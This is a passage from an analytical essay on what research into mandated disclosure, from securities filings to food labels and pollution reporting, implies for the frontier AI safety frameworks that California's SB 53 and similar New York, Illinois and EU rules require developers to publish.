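# What research on mandated disclosure implies for published frontier AI safety frameworks

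## What must AI developers publish, and whom is it meant to influence?

A frontier safety framework describes how an AI developer assesses and limits the risk that its most capable models will contribute to a catastrophe. It covers all of the developer's leading models, and the developer revises it as the models and the tests for them change. Several companies published frameworks before any law required them to. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish one. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later, and the European Union has a related duty.

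These laws rely largely on mandated disclosure, meaning a legal duty to provide information but not to achieve any particular result. Legislators have long used it for company accounts, privacy notices, food labels and pollution. Some firms changed their conduct once they had to publish, but others mostly just revised their paperwork. It is not yet clear which response to expect from AI developers, and it depends partly on what the laws require them to disclose.

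### The framework and the documents around it

The core of a typical framework is a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of capability, the developer promises to have stated safeguards in place before going further. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches it if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model at that level until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself judges what help is meaningful and which safeguards are sufficient.

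The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls the document a "frontier AI framework" and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute materially to the incident, either by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

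People outside the field easily confuse the framework with three other documents that SB 53 also governs. The first is the transparency report, SB 53's term for the information due when a model is released. A developer may include this information in a system card, which describes one model's capabilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it applied. The second is an incident report, which covers something that has already gone wrong. The third is a confidential filing about models that the developer runs inside the company, possibly long before any customer sees them.

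| Document | Subject | Timing under SB 53 | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Standing rules for all of a developer's frontier models | In force continuously, with a review at least once a year | Anyone |
| System card or transparency report | One model and the results of its risk assessments | At or before the model's release | Anyone |
| Critical safety incident report | One event | Within 15 days of discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
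| Internal-use risk summary | Catastrophic risk from models in use inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Staff of the same office who need to know |

The public therefore gets the developer's plans and pre-release test results, while reports of failures go to the state. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, so outside readers will have little evidence for judging whether a particular framework worked. The Act also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It includes the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds, only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

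### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. It must write a framework, publish it conspicuously on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must address ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, the mitigations it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from its internal use of models.

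The developer describes how it "approaches" each topic. The California Legislature did not set its own capability threshold or prescribe any particular test or safeguard, so two developers could publish very different thresholds for the same danger and both comply.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not define "material", but the natural reading is a revision that changes what a commitment requires of the developer, rather than a correction or clarification. The Act also does not forbid a developer from weakening a commitment. The 30 days run from the modification, so a developer can change its rules before explaining the change to the public.

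SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. No official has to approve a redaction beforehand. Readers can see roughly why something was removed but cannot test the justification.

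The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Every large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a developer that ignores its framework for three months has committed one violation or many. A developer below the revenue threshold that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a basic transparency report and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it faces no civil penalty under the Act if it doesn't comply.

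SB 53 not only requires developers to publish, but also requires them to keep the promises they wrote for themselves and bans materially false or misleading statements. Suppose, for example, that a large developer's framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it.

- If the developer never puts the framework on its website, it breaks the duty to publish.
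- If it publishes the framework and then releases an untested model, it breaks its own promise. The attorney general can seek a penalty even though no law required the test in the first place.
- If it writes in the system card that the test took place, it makes a false statement. It has a defence only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the duty to publish is mandated disclosure in the strict sense. The duty to comply works more like a contract whose terms one party wrote alone, and the ban on false statements resembles the antifraud rules that accompany securities filings. Research on disclosure in other industries is therefore of limited use here. If a food label had no effect on recipes, that would be a reason to doubt the value of publication, but it would be little evidence of whether the threat of a lawsuit from the attorney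 general makes a developer keep a written promise.

The duties can also conflict. A precise commitment gives readers more information, but it gives the attorney general more to enforce, so a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer a vague one. For example, a developer could publish a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards", which would be hard to break.

### The other three regimes

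Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have largely treated it as one. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original duties with ones close to California's. Developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and justify material modifications within 30 days. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York also adds a dedicated supervisor, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that large developers pay for. The office can write rules and may add further publication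 requirements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners from the start of 2027, and to publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2028. From the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must also hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report with appropriate redactions. Penalties match New York's. Neither California nor New York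 requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European Union directs disclosure primarily to a regulator rather than the public. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to demonstrate compliance. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter gives its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must publish only a summarised version, without sensitive material, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide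 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Why California chose publication

The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that the major developers already published frameworks, but it complained that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It named the government and the public as the audience for better information. It also wrote that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it did not make this a separate duty.

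Much of the reasoning comes from a group of scholars whom Newsom asked for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Policy should draw on developers' expertise, because they know their own models best, while "ensuring claims can be independently validated". The group treated publication as a means to accountability, but wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" because "companies can distort public understanding despite available evidence".

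Their main examples are tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly dismissed such projections as speculative. These histories are good evidence that firms conceal findings that threaten their business, but weaker evidence that a duty to publish changes what firms do. The tobacco case includes one disclosure duty, the single-line warning that the US government required on cigarette packets in 1966. Bommasani and colleagues consider that warning too timid, noting that companies had lobbied against anything stronger and that smokers changed their habits less than they might have. They also acknowledge that the effects of transparency "are often difficult to measure as they are diffuse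 and indirect".

They were more specific about the readers. Public agencies that buy AI systems could use the information for due diligence. Legislators could use it to judge whether to write further rules, and enforcement staff to decide where to focus limited resources. Companies that build products on someone else's model could adjust their own safeguards. The group recommended that policy often favour full publication over private filings, reasoning that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are frequently the first to notice harm. It also expected some pressure from the courts, since developers with suspect practices would be most exposed to lawsuits.

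Ordinary customers are a less promising audience for safety frameworks than for most mandated disclosures. A smoker who reads a warning can reduce a personal risk by quitting, but, as Bommasani and colleagues note, nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. A customer who leaves a developer after reading its framework is still exposed to the effects its models have on society.

SB 53 enacts the "trust" half of the formula more fully than the "verify" half. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, and its system cards must report the extent of their involvement, but it doesn't have to use any. The Act protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Those employees can compare the published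 text with what happens inside the company, while almost everyone else has to rely on what the developer chose to write.

A developer can meet its duty to publish a framework even if no outsider reads it. Publication itself can change a decision about training, security or release only if the developer expects a consequence from someone who reads the framework, such as a lawsuit, a lost contract, a damaging news story or perhaps a resignation. Its effect on the developer's behavior therefore depends on who reads the framework and what they can do in response.

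## How could publishing information change what a firm does?

Publishing information can change what a firm does in five ways. Customers or investors may react to what they read. Intermediaries, specialists who read documents on other people's behalf, may turn them into ratings or news. Regulators and courts may gain a promise they can enforce. Rivals may compare themselves with the firm. The firm's own managers may act on what they had to measure and sign, even if no outsider reads the document.

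### Five routes from a document to a decision

Securities law relies heavily on investors, and Georgiev (2026), in *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool*, describes how their reactions affect managers. Good information makes share prices more accurate. Accurate prices help bidders find badly run companies to take over, and managers whose pay depends on the share price lose money when it falls. Customers can exert similar pressure, but only if they have an alternative. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, discuss a US rule requiring employers to label hazardous substances at work. The rule had little impact, partly because workers who learned of a hazard often saw no easy way to leave the job or get their employer to switch to another substance.

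Intermediaries help readers who lack time or expertise. Charles Howland, a lawyer at the US Environmental Protection Agency, points out in The Regulatory Review's *Are Mandated Environmental, Health and Safety Risk Disclosures Really as Bad as iTunes License Agreements?* (2015) that people who live near a chemical plant can ask an environmental group what the plant's emissions data mean. Intermediaries usually have no power over the firm, so they rely on others to act on their ratings or on the firm's dislike of a bad one. That dislike may be enough to change what the firm does. In another 2015 essay for The Regulatory Review, the economist Ginger Zhe Jin cites the quality ratings that Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, posted for dialysis centres. Patient mortality later fell at the centres with negative ratings, although the ratings had no effect on overall patient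 numbers.

Regulators and courts can also compare a published statement with the facts. Legal scholar Eric Orts, writing in the same Regulatory Review series, argues that financial disclosure supports private lawsuits and government enforcement when a company lies or hides a material fact. Enforcement under SB 53 is narrower because only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty.

Some of the evidence on rivals and managers comes from interviews with people who write disclosures in the mutual fund industry, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* summarises. In a passage of that summary quoted in Jenkins (2026), *Disclosure: What's the Point?*, outside lawyers who serve several funds compare each client's practices with the market and tell it whether it is safely "in the antelope herd". This can spread good practice, but it can also lead a careful fund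 to relax its standards if it learns that it does more than its competitors.

For the annual update, lawyers, portfolio managers and risk staff work together to check whether the prospectus still matches what the fund does. If a manager drifts from the stated strategy, a lawyer can point to the text to restrain them. Jin gives a comparable example from car safety. Once US carmakers had to disclose how likely each SUV was to roll over, they could no longer claim not to know about the problem. They quantified the risk, measured it better over time and adopted industry standards to reduce it.

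The fund interviews show how disclosure could discipline managers, but not how often it does, and people who draft disclosures have a reason to think the work matters. The researchers also attribute the discipline partly to the threat of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforcement and shareholder lawsuits. A fund that faced neither might treat the annual update as paperwork.

Managers can also respond by learning less. Under US accounting rules, a company's duty to report separately on a line of business depends on whether its top decision-maker oversees that line's finances. Georgiev warns that firms may be tempted to keep the chief executive away from a line of business to avoid reporting on it. An AI developer that must publish its test results could have a similar reason to avoid tests that might embarrass it.

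### Why firms might disclose without a law

In theory, most firms should disclose voluntarily. Readers know that a firm with good news would want to share it, so they think less of a firm that stays silent. The better silent firms then have a reason to disclose, which makes the remaining ones look worse still. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of the argument in 1981.

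Suppose five firms have qualities of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. If a firm discloses its quality, readers value it at that quality. They value each silent firm at the average quality of all the silent firms.

1. If all five are silent, readers value each at 60. The firms at 80 and 100 do better by disclosing.
2. The three silent firms now average 40, so the firm at 60 discloses.
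3. The last two average 30, so the firm at 40 discloses.
4. Only the firm at 20 is left. Readers can infer its quality from its silence, and it gains nothing by speaking.

A legal duty to disclose would add nothing here, because readers already know every firm's quality. But this result depends on several assumptions, two of which often fail.

The first is that disclosure costs nothing. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 what happens when disclosure has a proprietary cost, meaning the loss a firm suffers because rivals or attackers can use what it discloses. Suppose that cost is 15. The firms at 80 and 100 still disclose, since they keep 65 and 85, both more than the 60 they would get if every firm stayed silent. The firm at 60 also discloses, since it keeps 45, more than the 40 it would get among the three silent firms. But the firm at 40 would keep only 25 by disclosing, against 30 by staying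 silent with the firm at 20, so both stay silent. This outcome depends partly on what readers initially assume about silent firms. If they already assumed the worst and valued any silent firm at 20, the firm at 40 would disclose and keep 25.

The other assumption is that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose instead that disclosure again costs nothing, but half the readers value any silent firm at 60, whatever the other firms do. A silent firm is then worth the average of the two halves' valuations. When the firms at 20, 40 and 60 are silent, the sceptical readers value them at their average of 40 and the trusting readers at 60, which gives 50. The firm at 60 therefore discloses. The two firms still silent are worth 30 to the sceptical readers and 60 to the trusting ones, or 45 on average. The firm at 40 would lose 5 by disclosing, so it stays silent, and so does the firm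 at 20.

| Firm's quality | Free disclosure, sceptical readers | Disclosure costs 15 | Free disclosure, half the readers trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Discloses, gets 100 | Discloses, keeps 85 | Discloses, gets 100 |
| 80 | Discloses, gets 80 | Discloses, keeps 65 | Discloses, gets 80 |
| 60 | Discloses, gets 60 | Discloses, keeps 45 | Discloses, gets 60 |
| 40 | Discloses, gets 40 | Silent, gets 30 | Silent, gets 45 |
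| 20 | Silent, gets 20 | Silent, gets 30 | Silent, gets 45 |

The same two firms stay silent in both cases, but a law forcing them to disclose would have different effects. Where disclosure is costly, readers already value the silent pair correctly on average. Under the law, readers would learn which firm is which, and each firm would pay 15. Where half the readers are too trusting, the market overvalues the pair by 15 on average, and the law would correct this at no cost. An outsider who sees only the silence can't tell which case applies.

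Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. This supports the explanation based on trusting readers, although a simple game can't show how specialists who have followed the same firms for years would behave. Readers of AI safety frameworks may get less feedback than most specialists, because California keeps incident reports confidential.

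Unravelling can also fail in ways the example doesn't capture. Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, could choose whether to post their hygiene grades. Jin reports that 48 percent of those that declined had earned an A.

Georgiev argues that the proprietary costs of disclosure are largely transfers, because a rival or customer gains what the disclosing firm loses, and that society should therefore worry about them less than firms do. This argument is reasonable for trade secrets, but not for information that helps someone steal a model or get around its safeguards, because the attacker's gain is also a loss to everyone else.

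A developer that has to publish can still withhold information by addressing a required topic so vaguely that it reveals almost nothing. A reader who finds a vague capability threshold has to decide whether the developer is hiding something, just as the receivers in the experiment did. The theory also assumes that a firm can prove what it discloses, but a framework consists mostly of promises about future conduct, which nobody can verify on the day of publication.

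### The action cycle

Even complete and truthful information may have no effect on the firm. Fung and colleagues studied fifteen disclosure policies in the United States and three international ones. They called the steps between publication and a change in conduct an "action cycle". The firm publishes information, users take it in and weigh it, and some act differently as a result. The firm notices, works out what their response means for it, and may then change its product or practices. Its next disclosure starts the cycle again.

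For the cycle to work, people must use the information in decisions they already make. They must see it as useful for getting something they want, receive it in a usable form when and where they decide, and understand it. Workers in one study, for example, understood only about 60 percent of the information on data sheets for hazardous chemicals. The firm must then consider users' reactions in its own decisions. If customers leave because of the information but managers blame the price, the cycle stops.

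Fung and colleagues also distinguish policies that merely change behaviour from effective ones, which advance their aims. A label meant to reduce heart disease, for example, might lead shoppers to choose cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. Safety frameworks could similarly change what developers do without making AI safer. If journalists scored developers on the number of tests in their frameworks, developers might add easy tests and leave out difficult ones.

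Some of the research examines only the early steps of the cycle. In *How Effective Are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?*, Fraas and Lutter (2016) searched major US rules issued between 2008 and 2013 for quantitative assessments of whether disclosure improved comprehension. A rule could improve comprehension without changing what firms do.

The cycle describes customers and investors well but managers less well. The dialysis centres seem to have improved even though patients did not leave, and a fund manager may make corrections before any investor sees the new prospectus. The cycle is also hard to maintain. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. Those that improved had organised groups representing users, content people could understand, and benefits for at least some of the firms required to disclose.

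### The case that mandated disclosure fails

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject mandated disclosure almost entirely. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they blamed its failure on lawmakers' politics, firms' incentives and, above all, readers' limited ability to use what they receive. They extended the argument into a book, which Ben-Shahar summarises in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). Five commentators responded to the book in The Regulatory Review's series *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), to which Howland, Jin and Orts contributed.

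Ben-Shahar and Schneider first argue that people don't read disclosures, because they dislike making decisions and put little effort into many of the ones they make. *TMI?*, Bubb's 2015 review of their book, repeats some of their evidence. In one study, half of patients wanted their doctor to choose the treatment, and in another, employees typically spent less than an hour designing their retirement portfolio. Almost nobody reads online terms before accepting them. Jin replies that people skip fine print mostly because of its format, and that she does read nutrition labels and compare rollover ratings. Ben-Shahar and Schneider answer in *Response to Disclosurites*, published in The Regulatory Review, that highly literate readers like her need help least.

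They also argue that people who do read disclosures can't use them. Lawmakers require disclosure because buyers know less than sellers, but buyers without expertise can't make much of technical information. Howland accepts this for iTunes licences and mortgages, but notes that people can turn to experts and campaign groups to interpret information about chemical hazards.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simplification solves the problem, because they think some choices can't be made simple. The annual percentage rate on a loan helps a borrower compare thirty-year fixed-rate mortgages, but it doesn't help them decide between paying less interest overall and paying less each month. The US Congress simplified its lending disclosures in 1980, and lawmakers faced the same complaints after the financial crisis. Bubb finds this argument convincing for disclosures meant to help people make well-considered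 decisions. But he notes that some disclosures aim only to push people in one direction, and these can work on readers who understand little.

Each disclosure also competes with all the others for readers' attention. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's opening essay for a Regulatory Review series, describes a mortgage form that a US agency carefully redesigned. The form did well in laboratory tests, but at the actual signing it is one of at least 50 that borrowers receive. No agency controls all the forms, so each has little reason to consider how much attention its own takes from the rest. This is probably Ben-Shahar and Schneider's most persuasive point about consumers, because designing a better form does not solve the problem.

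They are less convincing on intermediaries. They think a good intermediary replaces mandated disclosure and doesn't depend on it. But as Howland points out, companies were generally unwilling to reveal their data on toxic chemicals before the law required it, and many had not even gathered any, so an environmental group would have had little to interpret. The legal scholar Lauren Willis, also in The Regulatory Review, adds that intermediaries can be misled. Some businesses pay for their own online reviews, and drug companies sometimes hide unfavourable trial results.

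Ben-Shahar and Schneider's last premise is that disclosure requires little from lawmakers and offends few people, so lawmakers can adopt it and move on without solving the problem. Willis largely agrees, calling disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating", but disagrees about the remedy. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that a failed disclosure rule doesn't necessarily need a replacement, while Willis wants the law to stop firms from using fine print to take away customers' rights.

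Jin objects more broadly that the book judges disclosure by how well consumers use it, when firms may improve for other reasons. She cites water utilities as well as dialysis centres. Large utilities cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent after they had to disclose contaminant levels, although their customers could hardly switch suppliers. She also argues that firms would not bother to manipulate a disclosure that had no effect on their business. That is true, but manipulation shows only that the disclosure matters commercially, not that it improves conduct. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede a few modest successes but say that failures far outnumber them. Bubb's conclusion that we should test which mandates work is better supported than a general presumption against disclosure.

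### Does the argument reach documents written for experts?

In the *Response to Disclosurites*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider limit their thesis to rules that make one party to a transaction inform the other so that the other can decide better. The thesis does not cover emissions reports to an environmental agency or a bank's reports to its supervisor, so the confidential reports that SB 53 requires also fall outside it. A published safety framework is a less clear case, because customers can read it, but so can legislators, enforcement staff and researchers, who are not reading it as buyers.

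Low readership is a much weaker objection to disclosure when the readers are experts. Georgiev argues that critics of securities disclosure wrongly apply assumptions from consumer protection, because a share price can reflect what a few informed traders know and so benefit investors who never read a filing. A safety framework has no price of its own that could reflect what its readers know. Expert readers have to influence the developer in other ways, such as through a news story, a contract or a lawsuit, so their ability to do this matters more than their number.

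Complexity is also less of an obstacle for expert readers, since a biologist can understand a threshold for weapons risk that would baffle most customers. But expertise doesn't help much if the threshold is vague or the developer doesn't publish the evidence for its judgement. Orts objects that much of the fine print Ben-Shahar and Schneider mock was written by companies' lawyers to protect their clients, not because any government required it. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework but lets them choose the wording, so they could write a required document to protect themselves too.

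The claim that intermediaries don't need a mandate only partly applies to AI. Researchers can test a released model without the developer's help, but they can't examine one that the company uses only internally. However, several developers published frameworks before SB 53, so the law has added less new information than the first chemical reporting rules did.

A legislature can pass a disclosure law and consider the matter settled, even if every expert reads the documents. California enacted SB 53, a disclosure law, the year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. This is consistent with the pattern but doesn't show that disclosure displaced a stricter law, because SB 1047 had already failed.

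### How to tell whether disclosure caused a change

Many studies of disclosure compare firms before and after a new rule, but harm could fall after the rule for other reasons. It may have been falling already. Scandals often prompt new disclosure laws, and the scandal itself may have led firms to change. Howland notes that environmental disclosure usually accompanies direct limits on pollution, so factories may have become cleaner because of the limits rather than the publicity. A reported fall in harm may also reflect a change in how firms count it.

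In Jin's dialysis example, a centre could also have received a bad rating partly because it had an unlucky year, and its results would then tend to improve the next year even if nobody had published anything. The improvement she describes is consistent with disclosure working, but the before-and-after comparison alone can't prove that disclosure caused it.

Difference-in-differences studies deal with some of these problems by comparing the change in firms under a new rule with the change over the same period in firms outside it. Suppose a law makes some factories publish their injury rates, and injuries there fall from 50 to 40 per thousand workers. At similar factories outside the law, they fall from 50 to 44. Injuries fell by 10 per thousand under the law and by 6 outside it, so the law's estimated effect is a fall of 4 per thousand.

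The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The estimate will be wrong if something else affects only one group, such as a safety inspection campaign that starts at the same time. It will be too small if factories the law doesn't cover copy those it does. If the law combines publication with penalties, the estimate measures their combined effect.

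All of these difficulties apply to SB 53. It combines a duty to publish with a duty to comply. It took effect for all large frontier developers on the same day, and there are few similar companies outside it to compare them with. The catastrophes it aims to prevent are so rare that counting them before and after would not show whether the law had worked. Researchers would have to look for changes in what developers do more often, such as running tests, tightening security or delaying a release.

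## What do securities filings show about disclosure that few people read?

Companies that sell shares to the US public have had to publish financial information since the 1930s, and economists have studied the effects for more than sixty years. Most of this research is about whether mandatory disclosure helps investors. A smaller part is about real effects, which are changes in what a firm does rather than in what it says or what its shares are worth. The most relevant study of real effects covers a mine safety rule that made companies repeat information that was already public.

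### Did the mandates help investors?

The early studies found little benefit. George Stigler's *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) compared new shares sold in the 1920s with those sold after the Second World War, when companies had to register new shares with the SEC and publish a prospectus. Measured against the market over each issue's first five years, buyers on average did little better under the law. Results varied less between issues, which could be a benefit, but a law that simply kept risky new companies out of the market would produce the same pattern.

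*Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (Benston, 1973) examined the 1934 law that made listed companies publish regular reports. Many companies on the New York Stock Exchange already published their sales figures, so Benston compared them with those that did not. If investors had learned something important from the newly published figures, the two groups' share prices should have behaved differently after the law, but he found no measurable difference. His comparison tests only the value of the extra figures, because both groups also became liable for false statements in their reports and any benefit from that would not appear as a difference between them.

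Congress gave later researchers a better comparison in 1964, when it extended the reporting duties to larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that shares in the most affected companies gained about 3.5 percent more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From the time the law was first proposed until it took effect, the extra gain was more than 10 percent.

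This is fairly strong evidence that investors valued the law. But the law also extended rules on shareholder votes and insiders' trading, so publication may explain only part of the gain. Some of the gain may also have been a transfer from company insiders, who could no longer take as much for themselves.

Smaller companies often found the cost of filing too high. In 1999 the SEC approved a rule that companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation service for small stocks, had to file regular reports or leave. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (2005) that most companies not already filing left, usually for a less regulated market. Shares in the companies that stayed and began filing became easier to trade. Anyone who looked only at those companies would have overestimated the rule's benefit. AI developers can't avoid SB 53 as easily,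 because it applies to them whether or not they sell shares.

### How a few readers can move a price

Few people read the typical annual report in the first days after it comes out. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, studied server logs from 2003 to 2012 for EDGAR, the SEC's online database. They found that investors requested the average listed company's annual report (10-K) only 28.4 times on the day of filing and the day after. A passage of the paper quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2018) gives a median of nine requests on the filing date. These counts understate the readership, because many professionals get filings through services such as Bloomberg.

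Disclosure can work with few readers if those readers have money to invest. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and a fund manager finds a pension shortfall in the notes to the accounts that makes the shares worth only $45. She can profit by selling until the price gets close to $45. Someone who buys the shares the following week pays roughly what they are worth without having read the notes. The company's managers also see the price fall and may have to explain it to their board.

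This process has a limit, which Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980: if prices always reflected everything in the reports, nobody could profit from reading them, and nobody would pay to do it. Some errors therefore have to remain in prices to reward the people who look for them. To profit, a reader also has to be able to trade cheaply and in large enough amounts, and above all, the information has to affect what the shares are worth. A fund manager therefore has no financial reason to study a danger that would mainly harm people who do not own the company.

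### Why reports became longer and vaguer

Annual reports roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013. In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) used software to sort these reports into 150 topics. Three topics accounted for virtually all of the growth: fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors, the section in which a company lists what could go wrong. New requirements from the SEC and the body that sets US accounting standards explained most of the growth. The reports also became more repetitive, harder to read and more reliant on boilerplate, meaning standard wording that would fit any company, over the same years. Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, similarly argued in The Regulatory Review that filings contain too much repetition and too much that investors cannot use.

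More specific text seems to help the people who read it. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu, 2016) measured how much of each risk-factor section consisted of names, places, dates and amounts. A section that names the factory a company depends on would score higher than one that warns only of "supply disruptions". When the sections were more specific, the market reacted more strongly to the reports and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks. But companies choose how specific to be, and those with more to report may also write more specifically, so these associations don't show that a rule requiring specific text would make readers better informed.

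Companies write generic warnings partly because warnings help protect them from lawsuits. Investors can sue a company for leaving out foreseeable problems, which gives companies a strong incentive to include even tiny details (Harvard Magazine, 2019). Congress added another incentive in 1995 with a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. An investor who sues over a forecast loses if the company labelled it as a forecast and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. The investor also loses if they can't prove that the person who made the forecast knew it was false. Some courts treat these as separate defences, so in those courts good enough warnings can protect even a forecast that the managers did not believe.

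Suppose a drug company predicts that regulators will approve its new drug by June. If it also warns that too few patients have enrolled in its final trial, it has a strong defence should approval come late. If it adds only that "actual results may differ", a court may reject the warning as boilerplate. The defence therefore depends on specific warnings, but the company's lawyers cannot know in advance which risk a court will later consider important. Because leaving out a warning could lose them the case and adding one costs almost nothing, the safest approach is to list every risk they can think of, preferably in wording that has already held up in court for another company.

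The protection applies to private lawsuits but not to SEC enforcement, and it does not cover false statements about present facts. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue part of a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company. They alleged that Alphabet had described a security problem in its filings as a mere possibility when it already knew about the problem.

SEC staff put some pressure on companies to improve their filings. They must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, and they can send a comment letter asking the company to explain or improve a passage. If a company warns that it "may" lose an important customer, for instance, they can ask whether it has already lost one. The company has to reply, and the SEC later publishes the correspondence. Stephen Brown, Xiaoli Tian and Jennifer Wu Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect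 of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies that had not received a letter revised their own risk factors more after the SEC had questioned an industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers.

Comment letters can therefore make text more informative, and one letter can influence several companies. But boilerplate still increased overall during years when the staff were carrying out these reviews.

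### Changes in wording that investors missed

Boilerplate can be informative when it changes. If a company's lawyers normally copy last year's text, they probably have a reason for rewriting a paragraph. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared the wording of companies' quarterly and annual reports over time. It tested an investment strategy that bought shares in companies that had changed little and bet against those that had changed a lot. The best version earned 1.88 percent a month, or over 22 percent a year, beyond what its exposure to ordinary market risks would explain. Changes in wording also predicted later profits, news and bankruptcies.

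Share prices did not react when the companies filed the changed reports. The losses came later, although anyone could have compared the two versions on the day of filing. In principle, a few professional readers can correct a price, but they seem to have missed fairly simple clues for months at a time. The 1.88 percent is the highest of several estimates and does not subtract trading costs. Even so, the study is a good reason to doubt that a company's share price will fall quickly when it discloses bad news in a long document.

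Readers of safety frameworks could use the same method and compare each version with the one before. They would learn what had changed but could not test statistically whether the changes predict anything, because only a handful of developers publish frameworks. Cohen and colleagues had decades of stock returns for thousands of companies.

### Mine safety: publishing the same facts twice

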